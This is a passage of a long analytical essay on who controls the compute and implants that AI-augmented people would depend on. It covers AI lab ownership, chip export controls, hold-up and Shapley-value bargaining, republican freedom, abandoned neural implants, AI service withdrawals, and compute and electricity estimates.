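Amazon and Google show that control can also come without votes. They own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic, Zinner reports, all in shares without ordinary votes, but they also own most of the compute Anthropic uses. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Zinner puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about $71 billion due within twelve months. The contracts set out when suppliers must provide financing and what happens if Anthropic misses a rent payment. Zinner rightly adds that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

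At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board. The foundation holds 26 percent of the company and Microsoft holds 27 percent, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), so Microsoft owns slightly more but has less say over who runs it. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation has a large financial interest in the company, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). That interest gives the foundation more to spend on its mission, but also a reason to hesitate before slowing the company down.

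State governments also have some control over OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions when they allowed its restructuring in October 2025. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expects OpenAI to ask for changes if its structure interferes with selling shares to the public. That sale could happen in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

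### Why it is easy to keep people away from compute

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues gave the first full account of why compute is a good point of control in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Big AI data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power and so many chips. Officials can count the chips and estimate what they can do. A few companies control the supply of chips. Compute is also excludable, meaning its owner can stop others from using it.

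The owner of a data center can exclude people from it, as a factory owner can, by controlling its doors and power supply. Two customers also can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Data, algorithms and trained models can be copied without removing the original. A company can exclude people from a model only while it keeps the parameters secret. Once it publishes an open-weight model, it can't recall the copies, although anyone who wants to run one still needs chips.

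Renting out chips makes it even easier to cut someone off, because a cloud company can close an account remotely, while a company that has sold a chip would have to find it and take it back.

Sastry and colleagues also argue that a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms let people do more with the same chips. They warn that controls on compute could invade privacy and concentrate power, and they want governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

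The US government has used its ability to deny others access to chips most forcefully against China. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Its rules also cover some products made abroad with American technology, so it can stop a factory in Taiwan from making certain chips for a Chinese customer. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China.

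Chip designers quickly built products that stayed just inside the American limits. A revised rule in 2023 multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and restricted data center chips that scored 4,800 or more. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, scores about 296 × 8, or 2,400, but it moves data to and from memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal when running a model. Epoch counts the H20 as only 0.15 of an H100, so its figures for Chinese compute probably understate how useful these chips are for answering users' questions.

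American policy has also changed repeatedly. The government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose performance score is more than three times the 2023 limit, if the government received 25 percent. The controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but Chinese companies can still rent it abroad, and some have obtained smuggled chips.

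Export controls needn't apply only to rivals. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries, including Switzerland and Poland, to about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, unless buyers obtained special authorization. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Under that rule, even Swiss engineers with plenty of money and the best brain implants in the world would have needed US permission to buy chips beyond the cap.

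## Why owning an indispensable asset gives bargaining power

Someone who can keep others away from an asset can charge them for access, even while contributing nothing else. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) illustrates this with a publisher who hires a printer. Their contract covers a fixed number of copies. The publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't mention one, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether it happens. If the printer owns it, he can refuse until the publisher offers him a good part of the extra profit.

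Contracts have gaps like this because nobody can foresee and describe everything that might matter. Grossman and Hart distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights of control, which are all the others. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual rights. A subscription to an AI model might fix the price and the number of requests per month. It probably wouldn't limit how much the next version's judgment can differ from the current one's, so the company decides that, even if a user has built her working life around the current version.

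### Hold-up

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) define ownership as solely the right to exclude other people from an asset. Their example is a luxury yacht. At a cost of 100, a chef can learn a cuisine that will be useful only on this yacht. The only possible customer is a tycoon, who would value the service at 240. The yacht also needs a skipper, who is easy to replace. The parties can't write a contract in advance that covers all this, so they bargain over the 240 after the chef has paid for his training.

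If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon. Splitting the 240 equally among the three would give the chef 80, which is 20 less than the 100 it costs him to learn the cuisine. He expects this loss and doesn't train, so the group misses out on a gain of 140. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can hire another skipper and split the 240 between them. The chef then gets 120, which more than covers the cost of his training.

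Economists call the chef's problem hold-up. Once he has paid for a skill that works only with someone else's asset, the owner can demand part of what the skill earns. The skipper is easy to replace as a sailor, but while he owns the yacht, the others need his agreement to use it. Ownership alone is worth 80 to him.

Someone who spent years learning to think with one company's neural link would be in much the same position as the chef. In Hart and Moore's terms, the company's asset would be essential to her, meaning that her investment in the skill brings her no return without it. Any algebra she learned along the way would still be useful anywhere. Control of a machine can also give its owner some control over the people who need it, even before any bargaining starts. Hart and Moore point out that workers who will need an owner's permission later have a reason to act in the owner's interest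 now.

These arguments don't show that users ought to own the data centers. Grossman and Hart stress that when an asset changes hands, the new owner has more incentive to invest and the old owner has less. If users could claim time on data centers whenever they liked, fewer companies would build them. According to Hart and Holmstrom's (2002) summary of the theory in *Theory of Firm Scope*, an asset should go to the people whose investments matter most, or to people whose skills nobody else can supply. An AI company that spends billions on training has a strong claim by the first standard.

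Hart and Moore expect people to reach the best arrangement by trading, with the person who gains most from control buying out the others. But their model assumes that everyone can afford to do so. An implant user can't outbid Microsoft for a data center, however much she would gain from controlling it. Buying Anthropic's public stock would give her a claim on profits but almost no control.

### Splitting an output of 100

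To predict how the parties will divide what they produce, Hart and Moore use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the parties arrive one at a time in random order. Each receives the amount by which their arrival raises what the people present can produce. A party's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

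Here P is the group that arrived before party i, and v is what a group can produce without outside help. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the result as an unbiased measure of what someone can expect to add to a randomly formed group.

Suppose an AI owner and a user produce 100 together and nothing apart, and each receives the average of what they add when they arrive first and when they arrive second. The user adds nothing when she arrives first and 100 when she arrives second, so she gets 50. If the owner's AI can make 80 without her, she adds only 20 when she arrives second, and her share falls to 10. If instead she can make 40 alone on her own hardware and the owner can make nothing alone, she adds 40 when she arrives first and 100 when she arrives second, so she gets 70.

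With two parties, each gets what they could make alone plus half of what they gain by working together:

φ_user = v(user) + ½ × [v(both) − v(user) − v(owner)]

Under the formula, how much a user gains from an augmentation depends on whether she can use it without the owner's AI. In the earlier case, where the user gets 50, a neural link that raises the joint output to 140 but works only with the owner's AI would bring her share to 70, so she would keep half of the improvement. If she instead acquired an ability that also raised the joint output to 140 but was worth 40 to her even when working alone, she would get 90 and keep all of the improvement.

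A rival owner also helps the user. With two owners who could each supply the AI, there are six orders of arrival. The user comes first in two of them and adds nothing. In the other four, an owner is already there and she adds 100. Averaged over the six orders, she gets 66.7 and each owner gets 16.7.

A neural link may require several assets, as the yacht did. If one company owns the implant, another owns the AI, and the user can't replace either, the user and the two companies each get 33.3. If a single company owned both, the user would get 50, because she would have one fewer party to pay. So OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs isn't necessarily bad for future users. Hart and Moore similarly think the yacht's hull and galley should belong to the same person, because neither is any use alone. But the user would get even more, 66.7, if she controlled the implant herself and could choose between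 two rival AI companies. A company that owned both could prevent this by making its implant work only with its own AI.

These figures apply to bargaining between equally tough parties, but real bargaining may be less even. A company with millions of customers can wait out a dispute with one customer more easily than that customer can wait to get part of her mind back. Hart and Moore say their main ideas also hold under several other ways of dividing the output, including some that allow for differences in bargaining ability.

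### Making everyone more capable

Musk's hope for a planet of Kryptonians depends on what happens when many people gain the same abilities. Shapley and Shubik (1967), in *Ownership and the Production Function*, studied a similar question about a capitalist and landless peasants. Replace the land with an AI that one owner controls, and the peasants with n interchangeable users. Let f(k) be the output of the AI with k users. The owner is equally likely to arrive after 0, 1, 2 or any other number of users up to n, so

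φ_owner = [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(n)] / (n + 1)

If the work needs only one user, the output f is zero with no users and 100 with one or more. The owner gets 100 × n/(n + 1), and the n users divide the rest. If each user instead adds another 100, the owner gets half of the total and each user gets 50.

| Number of users | Owner's share when one user is enough | Each user's share when one is enough | Owner's share when every user adds 100 | Each user's share when every user adds 100 |
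|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 100 | 50 |
| 9 | 90 | 1.1 | 450 | 50 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.01 | 4,950 | 50 |

In a town where only one woman can do a certain job with the AI, she and the AI's owner produce 100 together and get 50 each. Augmentation then doubles the job's output and enables eight of her neighbors to do it just as well. If there is still only one such job, the owner gets 180 and each of the nine gets about 2.2. The town is richer and its people more capable, but the woman has lost nearly all her bargaining power because she is now easy to replace. If there is enough work for all nine, each produces 200 with the AI and keeps 100, twice what the woman got before.

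These very different outcomes depend on one assumption about whether an additional capable person adds to output or only competes for the same place. Reality will often fall in between. With ten places and ten users, each worth 100, every user gets 50. An eleventh user reduces each user's share to 41.7. *Worked Examples of Shapley Values*, a LessWrong post, includes a case with the same proportions, where one surplus worker lowers each worker's value from $250 to $208.33.

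Across a whole economy, the assumption that extra people add output is probably closer to the truth, since a more capable population usually finds more to do. But some contests have a fixed number of winners. Only one candidate can win a Senate seat, however clever the candidates become. Places may also be scarce because the owner has too few chips to serve everyone.

The Shapley value gives traders on the crowded side of a market more than perfect competition would. Shapley considers a market in which some traders own left gloves, others own right gloves, and only pairs are worth anything. Applied to eight users and seven owners who can each serve one user, the Shapley value gives each user 34.1. Under perfect competition each user would get nothing, because the one left out would always offer to work for less. Shapley notes that traders on the crowded side could raise their price by agreeing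 to keep two of them out of the market, which is also how a strike or a guild can work.

### Depending on a good owner

A generous monopolist might let users keep the entire 100, but they would still be unfree by the account in Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). Pettit belongs to a tradition in political philosophy, going back to the Roman republic, that sees freedom as the absence of a master. In this view, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not they ever use it. A doorkeeper who could close any door controls where people go, even if every door is open. Pettit's other examples include the slave of a kindly master and the employee whose boss can fire her at any time.

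For Pettit, interference can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading someone about it. An AI company could do all of these to a customer by closing her account, raising her price or altering the model's answers. Altered answers would worry someone with a neural link most, because she might be relying on the same AI to notice the change.

Pettit also proposes testing whether people are free by asking whether they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Suppose a woman who thinks with a rented AI writes a post criticizing the company that owns it, then deletes the post in case someone at the company takes offense. She has adjusted her behavior to suit the owner, much as Hart and Moore expect workers to do, even though nobody has threatened her and the company may never have closed an account out of spite.

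Critics such as Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that this is just another way of describing the risk of interference. They see little to complain about if the owner is very unlikely to cut anyone off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the usual answer, that people still have a master even if that master is exceptionally benevolent and unlikely to interfere with them.

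The critics are right that risk matters, and a company that has behaved well for decades is better to depend on than a capricious one. But by that standard, even a small annual risk should concern implant users, because they may keep an implant for most of their lives. If the chance of losing access is 1 percent a year, the chance of losing it at some point in 40 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent.

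Pettit treats some forms of dependence as worse than others. Domination can be temporary or lasting, and it is weaker when interfering would be difficult or dangerous for the person with the power. He cares most about basic liberties such as speech, religion and the choice of occupation. Losing an AI that recommends films would be a nuisance, but Casey Harrell speaks through his implant and works full time with its help. Anyone who could switch it off at will would have power over both his speech and his choice of occupation.

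### When users can leave

Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, accepts Pettit's idea of freedom but thinks competitive markets can provide it. If a seller in such a market overcharges or mistreats customers, they go elsewhere and the seller loses money, so the seller can't interfere with impunity. Taylor draws on Adam Smith's observation that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers doesn't absolutely depend on any one of them. Taylor contrasts this with Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company dominated the labor market and workers had few other employers to turn to.

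Taylor's argument needs more than the existence of a rival. There must be many suppliers who don't collude, customers must know what is on offer, and leaving must cost little or nothing. A simple calculation shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose several rival suppliers would provide the same AI at cost, which can be set at zero, but moving to one of them costs the user s. Her outside option is then 100 − s. If her current supplier makes nothing without her and they split the gain from her staying, she gets

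(100 − s) + s/2 = 100 − s/2

If switching suppliers costs her 2, she gets 99 and her supplier has hardly any power over her. If switching costs her 60, she gets 70.

The maker of a user's implant may have more bargaining power over her than the owner of the data center, because changing implants would mean surgery and perhaps relearning how to control the device. Taylor wants governments to make it easier to leave a bad employer by offering relocation vouchers, seed money or a basic income. A comparable policy for implants would pay for replacement surgery.

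A user who can leave any one supplier may also be unable to do without all of them. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* develops this objection for workers, who may be able to quit any one job but lack a reasonable alternative to working for somebody. If every employer came to expect AI-augmented staff, a user might likewise be able to choose among five AI companies but have no practical way to refuse all five. An open-weight model on her own computer would be a real alternative only if it were good enough for her job.

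Arnold argues in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* that competition itself forces employers to use their power against workers' interests, so workers remain dominated even with many employers and an unconditional income. He is more convincing that competition causes harm than that employers are in charge. Competition could push AI companies to make their products habit-forming, but a company constrained by competition has less freedom to act on a whim, which makes it a poor fit for Pettit's picture of a master.

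An asset's owner can also come to depend on the people who use it. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argue that access to a critical resource can give people power, because they can specialize in using it and become valuable. Maurice Saatchi's clients had grown so used to working with him that they would have been much less productive without him. The first few dozen people with a company's implant may have some of this power. They can't easily take the device elsewhere, but the company can't easily replace them or their years of experience with it. The millionth customer would have much less power.

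### Contracts and regulation

A long contract could protect a user against hold-up. Grossman and Hart assume, to keep their model simple, that the parties can't settle any later production decisions in advance. In practice, a company could promise ten years of access to a particular model at a fixed price. But by the tenth year that model would be far out of date, and nobody can say today what should replace it. Large customers can negotiate detailed terms, as Anthropic has done for its data centers, but an individual usually has to accept the company's terms. A long contract could also make it harder for the user to leave for a better supplier.

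A company's reputation can fill some of the gaps, as Grossman and Hart acknowledge. A supplier that exploits its existing users will have trouble attracting new ones. Reputation protects users less when the company is running out of money or leaving the business, which is when providers are most likely to withdraw an implant or an AI service.

Governments can limit the owner's power. If the law required the company to supply the AI for 20, the user could keep 80 without needing anyone's goodwill. Whether this would also end the domination depends on what makes power arbitrary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views. In one, power stops being arbitrary when effective, commonly known rules reliably control it. Fixed prices, advance notice and a right of appeal might be enough. In the other, the people subject to the power must control it themselves. Pettit's example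 is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but only because she told him to. By that standard, users would need a say in the rules that govern their supplier.

Rules may also fail to keep up. The political theorist Frank Lovett, whom Taylor quotes, warns that people will keep finding subtler ways to turn wealth into domination, and that a state strong enough to stop them all might itself come to dominate people. An AI company that had to charge a fixed price could save money by quietly sending some customers' requests to a weaker model. To catch this, a regulator might have to examine the AI's answers to customers, which for someone who thinks with the AI would be close to having an official read her mind.

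## What happens when providers withdraw implants or AI services

*Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*, by Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues, lists eight companies that stopped supporting their neural implants, mostly because they ran out of money. Six of the companies had more than 4,300 users between them. The implants treated conditions such as pain, epilepsy and blindness, and none linked its user to an AI model, but these cases are the closest available evidence of what happens to people who depend on an implant when its supplier leaves.

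### Implant makers that ran out of money

Second Sight's Argus II gave partial sight to people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease. A camera mounted on glasses sent images through a small external computer to electrodes on the retina. About 350 people had the implant when the company announced in March 2020 that it was laying off more than 80 of its 108 employees. Upgrades and repairs stopped, and Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* reports that patients said they learned of this second-hand. The implants kept working, but the external parts could break. One man's video processor shattered that November, and he had to crowdsource a refurbished one.

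When Will McGuire ran Second Sight, he told Ophthalmology Times Europe that the company would supply new eyewear and processors "as needed". By 2022 it was replacing damaged parts case by case from limited stock. Its acting chief executive explained in Foundation Fighting Blindness' *Second Sight Agrees to Merger to Maintain Retinal and Cortical Prostheses Programs* (2022) that the company had shrunk from more than 120 employees to 12. It had invested over $300 million in artificial vision, but its Argus II retinal implant had brought in less than $32 million.

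Second Sight's website had also advertised "the capacity for future hardware and software upgrades". A user would have trouble enforcing that statement in court, because it describes what the device can accept and doesn't commit the company to making any upgrades.

The business merged in 2022 with a maker of drug implants. Its successor, Cortigent, had seven employees in December 2024, according to MedTech Dive. In August 2026 Cortigent agreed to merge with ClearOne, a former maker of conferencing equipment that had ended 2025 with $220,000 in unrestricted cash. Koff (2026) reports in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* that there is substantial doubt about whether either company can stay in business.

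More than 700 people had Autonomic Technologies' stimulator for cluster headaches when the company collapsed at the end of 2019. The stimulators need recalibrating, and neither patients nor their doctors could use the proprietary software that does it. Saver and Saver report that users regained access after another company bought the intellectual property and the FDA put the device on a faster route to approval. But Russo wrote in *Help in a technological no-man's land* (November 2025) that most users' devices had long since stopped working and that these users were again in severe pain. Both accounts could be right if the software came back too late, or only for some users.

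Markus Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer, has kept his own stimulator running with a great deal of effort. His skills gave him an alternative to depending on the provider, which most of the other 700 people with the implant didn't have.

NeuroVista tested an implant that warned people with epilepsy of coming seizures. Fifteen people in Australia received it, and it met the trial's criteria in 11 of them. The company then failed to raise more money and went bankrupt in 2013. One participant, Rita Leggett, had come to rely on the warnings. Her husband offered to buy the device, but the company refused, partly because it contained proprietary parts. Surgeons removed it against her wishes. "I would've done anything to keep it," she told researchers, according to the Star-Telegram.

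Owning the device wouldn't have been enough for Leggett, because its battery lasted three years and nobody was left to replace it or monitor the implant. *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, which draws on six years of interviews with one participant in a trial of this kind, reports persistent trauma after the implant's removal and suggests that the removal may have infringed her rights. Because this is a single case, it doesn't establish how severe the harm usually is.

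### Patients' legal claims

American courts have so far refused to recognize any general right to keep an experimental treatment after a trial, according to Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access*. In the leading cases, Amgen stopped its trials of a Parkinson's drug, and participants who believed it was helping them sued. Their consent form said they could choose to continue for another 24 months. The courts ruled against them because the form was an agreement with the researchers, and Amgen hadn't signed it.

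Saver and Saver expect courts to reject most implant patients' claims on the same reasoning, since the manufacturer usually controls the device but doesn't sign the consent form. A malpractice claim probably won't help either, because courts judge doctors largely by what other doctors customarily do, and the custom has been to offer little support after a clinical trial.

Patients can lose the use of an implant even when its maker stays in business. Carol Seeger's experimental implant had ended years of severe depression, but its battery died and her insurer wouldn't pay for a new one. She relapsed, according to UNB's *NIH funding cuts threaten patients with experimental brain implants*. Foulkes and colleagues cite studies in which symptoms returned after stimulation stopped, sometimes worse than before treatment.

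Some trial participants have been willing to take out second mortgages to keep their devices, according to the review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*. A supplier could exploit this by charging them a great deal. In the cases above, though, most of the companies had too little money to keep going, and none used the threat of withdrawal to get more money from patients.

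### AI and cloud services

AI companies have more often withdrawn services by choice. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf got some capacity from other suppliers, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts and promoted Google's Gemini. The OpenAI deal fell through, and Windsurf regained full access in July under a new owner, Cognition.

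Some exclusions cover whole countries. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its models in July 2024, and Chinese competitors offered free usage to those who switched. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies whose majority owners are based in China or other regions it doesn't serve, even if the companies operate elsewhere. A programmer in Singapore could therefore lose access to Claude if her employer's majority owner is based in China.

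Governments can also cause a withdrawal. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a large stake, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. In February 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government in court. The order gave the military six months to phase Claude out, which gives some idea of how long a large organization may need to replace an AI model.

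The most commonly cited case is disputed. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, had lost his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him, and had moved to the Swiss provider Proton. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged a process that ended with Khan being disconnected. It isn't clear from this who made the final decision. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package.

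A supplier's power to withdraw can also protect people. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere in August, within days of the first story. If so, the unit had already found an alternative by the time Microsoft enforced its terms.

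Ordinary users are more likely to lose a particular model than their whole account. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but quickly restored it for paying customers after many users complained. In February 2026 it permanently retired the model from ChatGPT with two weeks' notice, saying that only about one user in a thousand still chose it each day.

AI providers also tighten usage limits for existing subscribers. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly caps to its Claude subscriptions, which it expected to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. Those affected could pay for more usage, use Claude less or leave, but they couldn't keep the old terms.

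### Who could switch

Khan could open another email account, but he would have to give the new address to everyone who wrote to him. Windsurf had incomplete substitutes within days, but some of its customers specifically wanted Claude. People attached to GPT-4o could choose from many other chatbots, but none was an exact copy of it.

Switching implants costs far more than switching AI services because it requires surgery. Saver and Saver cite an estimate of $40,000 to replace an obsolete spinal cord stimulator, enough to pay for a $20-a-month AI subscription for about 167 years.

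The medical risk of removal depends on the implant. Kouvas and colleagues report that Neuralink's leaders considered it feasible to remove its electrodes in the first three months, before scar tissue forms around the threads. But *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* describes five people who chose to have electrode arrays removed after more than a year, three of them without complications. One woman returned to her usual activities the day after surgery, though a small piece of brain tissue had come out with her array. In another participant, surgeons left some wire behind because they thought it unsafe to dig further.

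An implant user who lost access to an AI model might replace it the same day. But if the maker of her implant went out of business, she might have no replacement, because another company's device might not suit her condition or be available outside a trial.

### How common is withdrawal?

These cases don't show how often people lose their implants, because journalists cover companies that abandon patients and rarely cover implants that keep working. The 4,300 users on the list of failures seem to be a small minority compared with the more than one million cochlear implants. Researchers have barely studied the subject. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a review of 734 articles that found only seven relevant to the abandonment of neurological devices.

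Continued care seems much worse for people who receive implants in trials than for those who use established products. Foulkes and colleagues write that people who receive brain implants in trials "almost always" lose access to maintenance and care when the trial ends. This matters for neural links because nearly everyone who has one is in a trial.

Few of the hundreds of millions of people who use AI services are cut off completely, and most never have any trouble with their accounts. But companies routinely retire old models, so anyone who relies on one particular closed model should expect to lose it, probably within a few years.

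### Proposed protections

Saver and Saver want ethics boards, which approve trials in advance, to require manufacturers to post a bond, buy insurance or put money aside for patients. The money would then still be available if a manufacturer went bankrupt. A board could waive the requirement only in writing.

Setting aside $40,000 for each of 350 Second Sight users would take $14 million, about 44 percent of everything the Argus II earned but less than 5 percent of what the company invested. This estimate is rough because the $40,000 figure comes from a different kind of implant. Still, it suggests that investors could pay for such a fund at the start more easily than the company could build it from sales.

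Even patients with money can't buy support that no longer exists, so Kouvas and colleagues propose that companies place designs and software plans in escrow with a secure third party, allowing others to maintain the devices. They also want standard components, like the common USB-C charging port required by a European rule. Standard batteries would have helped some patients. Escrowed code would help only if someone had the legal right to use it and the necessary skill, which Möllmann-Bohle had.

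Saver and Saver worry that stronger duties could also discourage companies from making implants, and they see no good reason to protect neural implant patients more than people who lose other vital treatments. Some developers consider early trials a special case. One interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* called the lack of later access a gray area, because researchers repeatedly tell volunteers that they may not benefit. This is a fair point when the warnings are clear, but about a third of the participants in one study that Saver and Saver cite couldn't remember any discussion of later access, even within weeks of giving consent.

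Few of these protections are binding. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, says sponsors and researchers must arrange in advance to provide for participants who still need a treatment that proved beneficial and reasonably safe. It isn't a law, and it doesn't specify how much benefit is enough or how long support should last. An ethics board can make such support a condition of approving a trial. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* reports that one Dutch committee asked for free continued access in a brain-computer interface trial. In the United States, once a trial ends, a board has little power over the company beyond refusing to approve its next trial.

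Since January 2025, EU law has generally required manufacturers to give six months' warning before they stop supplying a medical device if stopping could cause serious harm, but it doesn't require them to keep supporting devices already implanted. The EU's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move their data to a competitor and, from January 2027, bans fees for switching. The Act doesn't help someone like Leggett, who wanted to stay with the same supplier.

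Anthropic commits to giving at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and in November 2025 it promised to preserve the parameters of these models for as long as the company exists. But a person who had spent ten years learning to think with a retired model would still need Anthropic's permission to use it, and chips to run it on.

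## Whether there is enough compute to augment everyone

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, or one for every 410 people on Earth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of only 12 to 16 million H100s was running, because a chip can take three to six months to go from sale to use. That much computing power is enough for everyone to chat with a large AI model for a few minutes a day, but far too little to give everyone an assistant that works with them all day.

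### A chip for every person

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said he wants every person to have a dedicated GPU, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI, so that AI can keep working for them while they sleep. This would take about 10 billion chips, according to TechRadar's *You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU*.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so a data center needs about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 and finds that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, close to New York State's peak demand. Dividing that by 20 million H100-equivalents gives 1.5 kilowatts each, close to the first estimate.

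With one H100-equivalent for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, the power needed is

8.2 billion × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 11.5 terawatts

The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Changemakr Asia. That is an average of 3.3 terawatts, so running a chip for everyone would take about three and a half times current use. TechRadar's figure, in petawatts, is about 70 times too high, but powering that many chips is still out of reach for now.

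Giving each person a hundredth of a chip is much more realistic. It would take 82 million H100-equivalents and about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA expects all the world's data centers, including those not used for AI, to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

The chips could arrive sooner than 2030. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace it would pass 82 million H100-equivalents during 2027. Newer chips also need less power for the same work. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025 while the power capacity of its data centers tripled each year, so each H100-equivalent needed about a quarter less power every year. After five more years of such gains, giving everyone one H100-equivalent would still take about 2.7 terawatts,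 more than 80 percent of the electricity the world uses today.

A personal chip would also waste hardware. The parameters of Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fill about 500 gigabytes, and one of Nvidia's GB300 chips holds only 288. Data centers run such models on racks of 72 linked chips. At each step the rack reads the parameters from memory once and uses them for every user. Its total output therefore keeps rising until about 870 people share it, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). So the cheapest way to give everyone a large model is to share big machines that few people could own individually. Smaller models can run on a laptop, but they are less capable.

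### From chips to hours of help

AI models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Epoch estimated how many tokens per second the AI model Kimi K2.6 could write if it ran on all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those chips make up about 40 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch calculated how long they would take to do the arithmetic and move the data, then corrected the result using 111 real test runs.

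Whether there is enough compute depends heavily on how much the model has to read. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 it writes, as in ordinary use, the chips could write 20 billion tokens per second. That falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, and to 500 million with 128,000, as in a long agent session.

These chips amount to about 8 million H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent could generate about 2,500, 750 or 60 tokens per second in the three cases. Measured speeds suggest that the first figure is reasonable. It equals about 5,900 tokens per second for each physical chip, while CoreWeave, a cloud company, reports about 6,500 for a GB200 and Nvidia reports about 9,400 for a GB300. Both companies ran DeepSeek R1, which has fewer parameters, and both had an interest in reporting high speeds.

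The number of H100-equivalents needed is then

people × AI sessions per person × (hours a day / 24) × tokens per second per session / tokens per second per H100-equivalent

Epoch takes 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed users will accept. If a model wrote at that speed for ten minutes a day for each person, as in light chat, it would generate 0.24 tokens per second per person, averaged over the day. That is about 2 billion tokens per second for the whole world, which 800,000 H100-equivalents could supply. The table compares this with an assistant that runs for all 16 waking hours and a team of ten agents that runs continuously.

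| Use by everyone on Earth | Input per 1,000 tokens written | H100-equivalents per person | H100-equivalents in total | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light chat, 10 minutes a day | 8,000 | 0.0001 | 0.8 million | 10 TWh |
| One assistant, 16 hours a day | 25,000 | 0.03 | 255 million | 3,100 TWh |
| Ten agents, 24 hours a day | 128,000 | 5.6 | 46 billion | 563,000 TWh |

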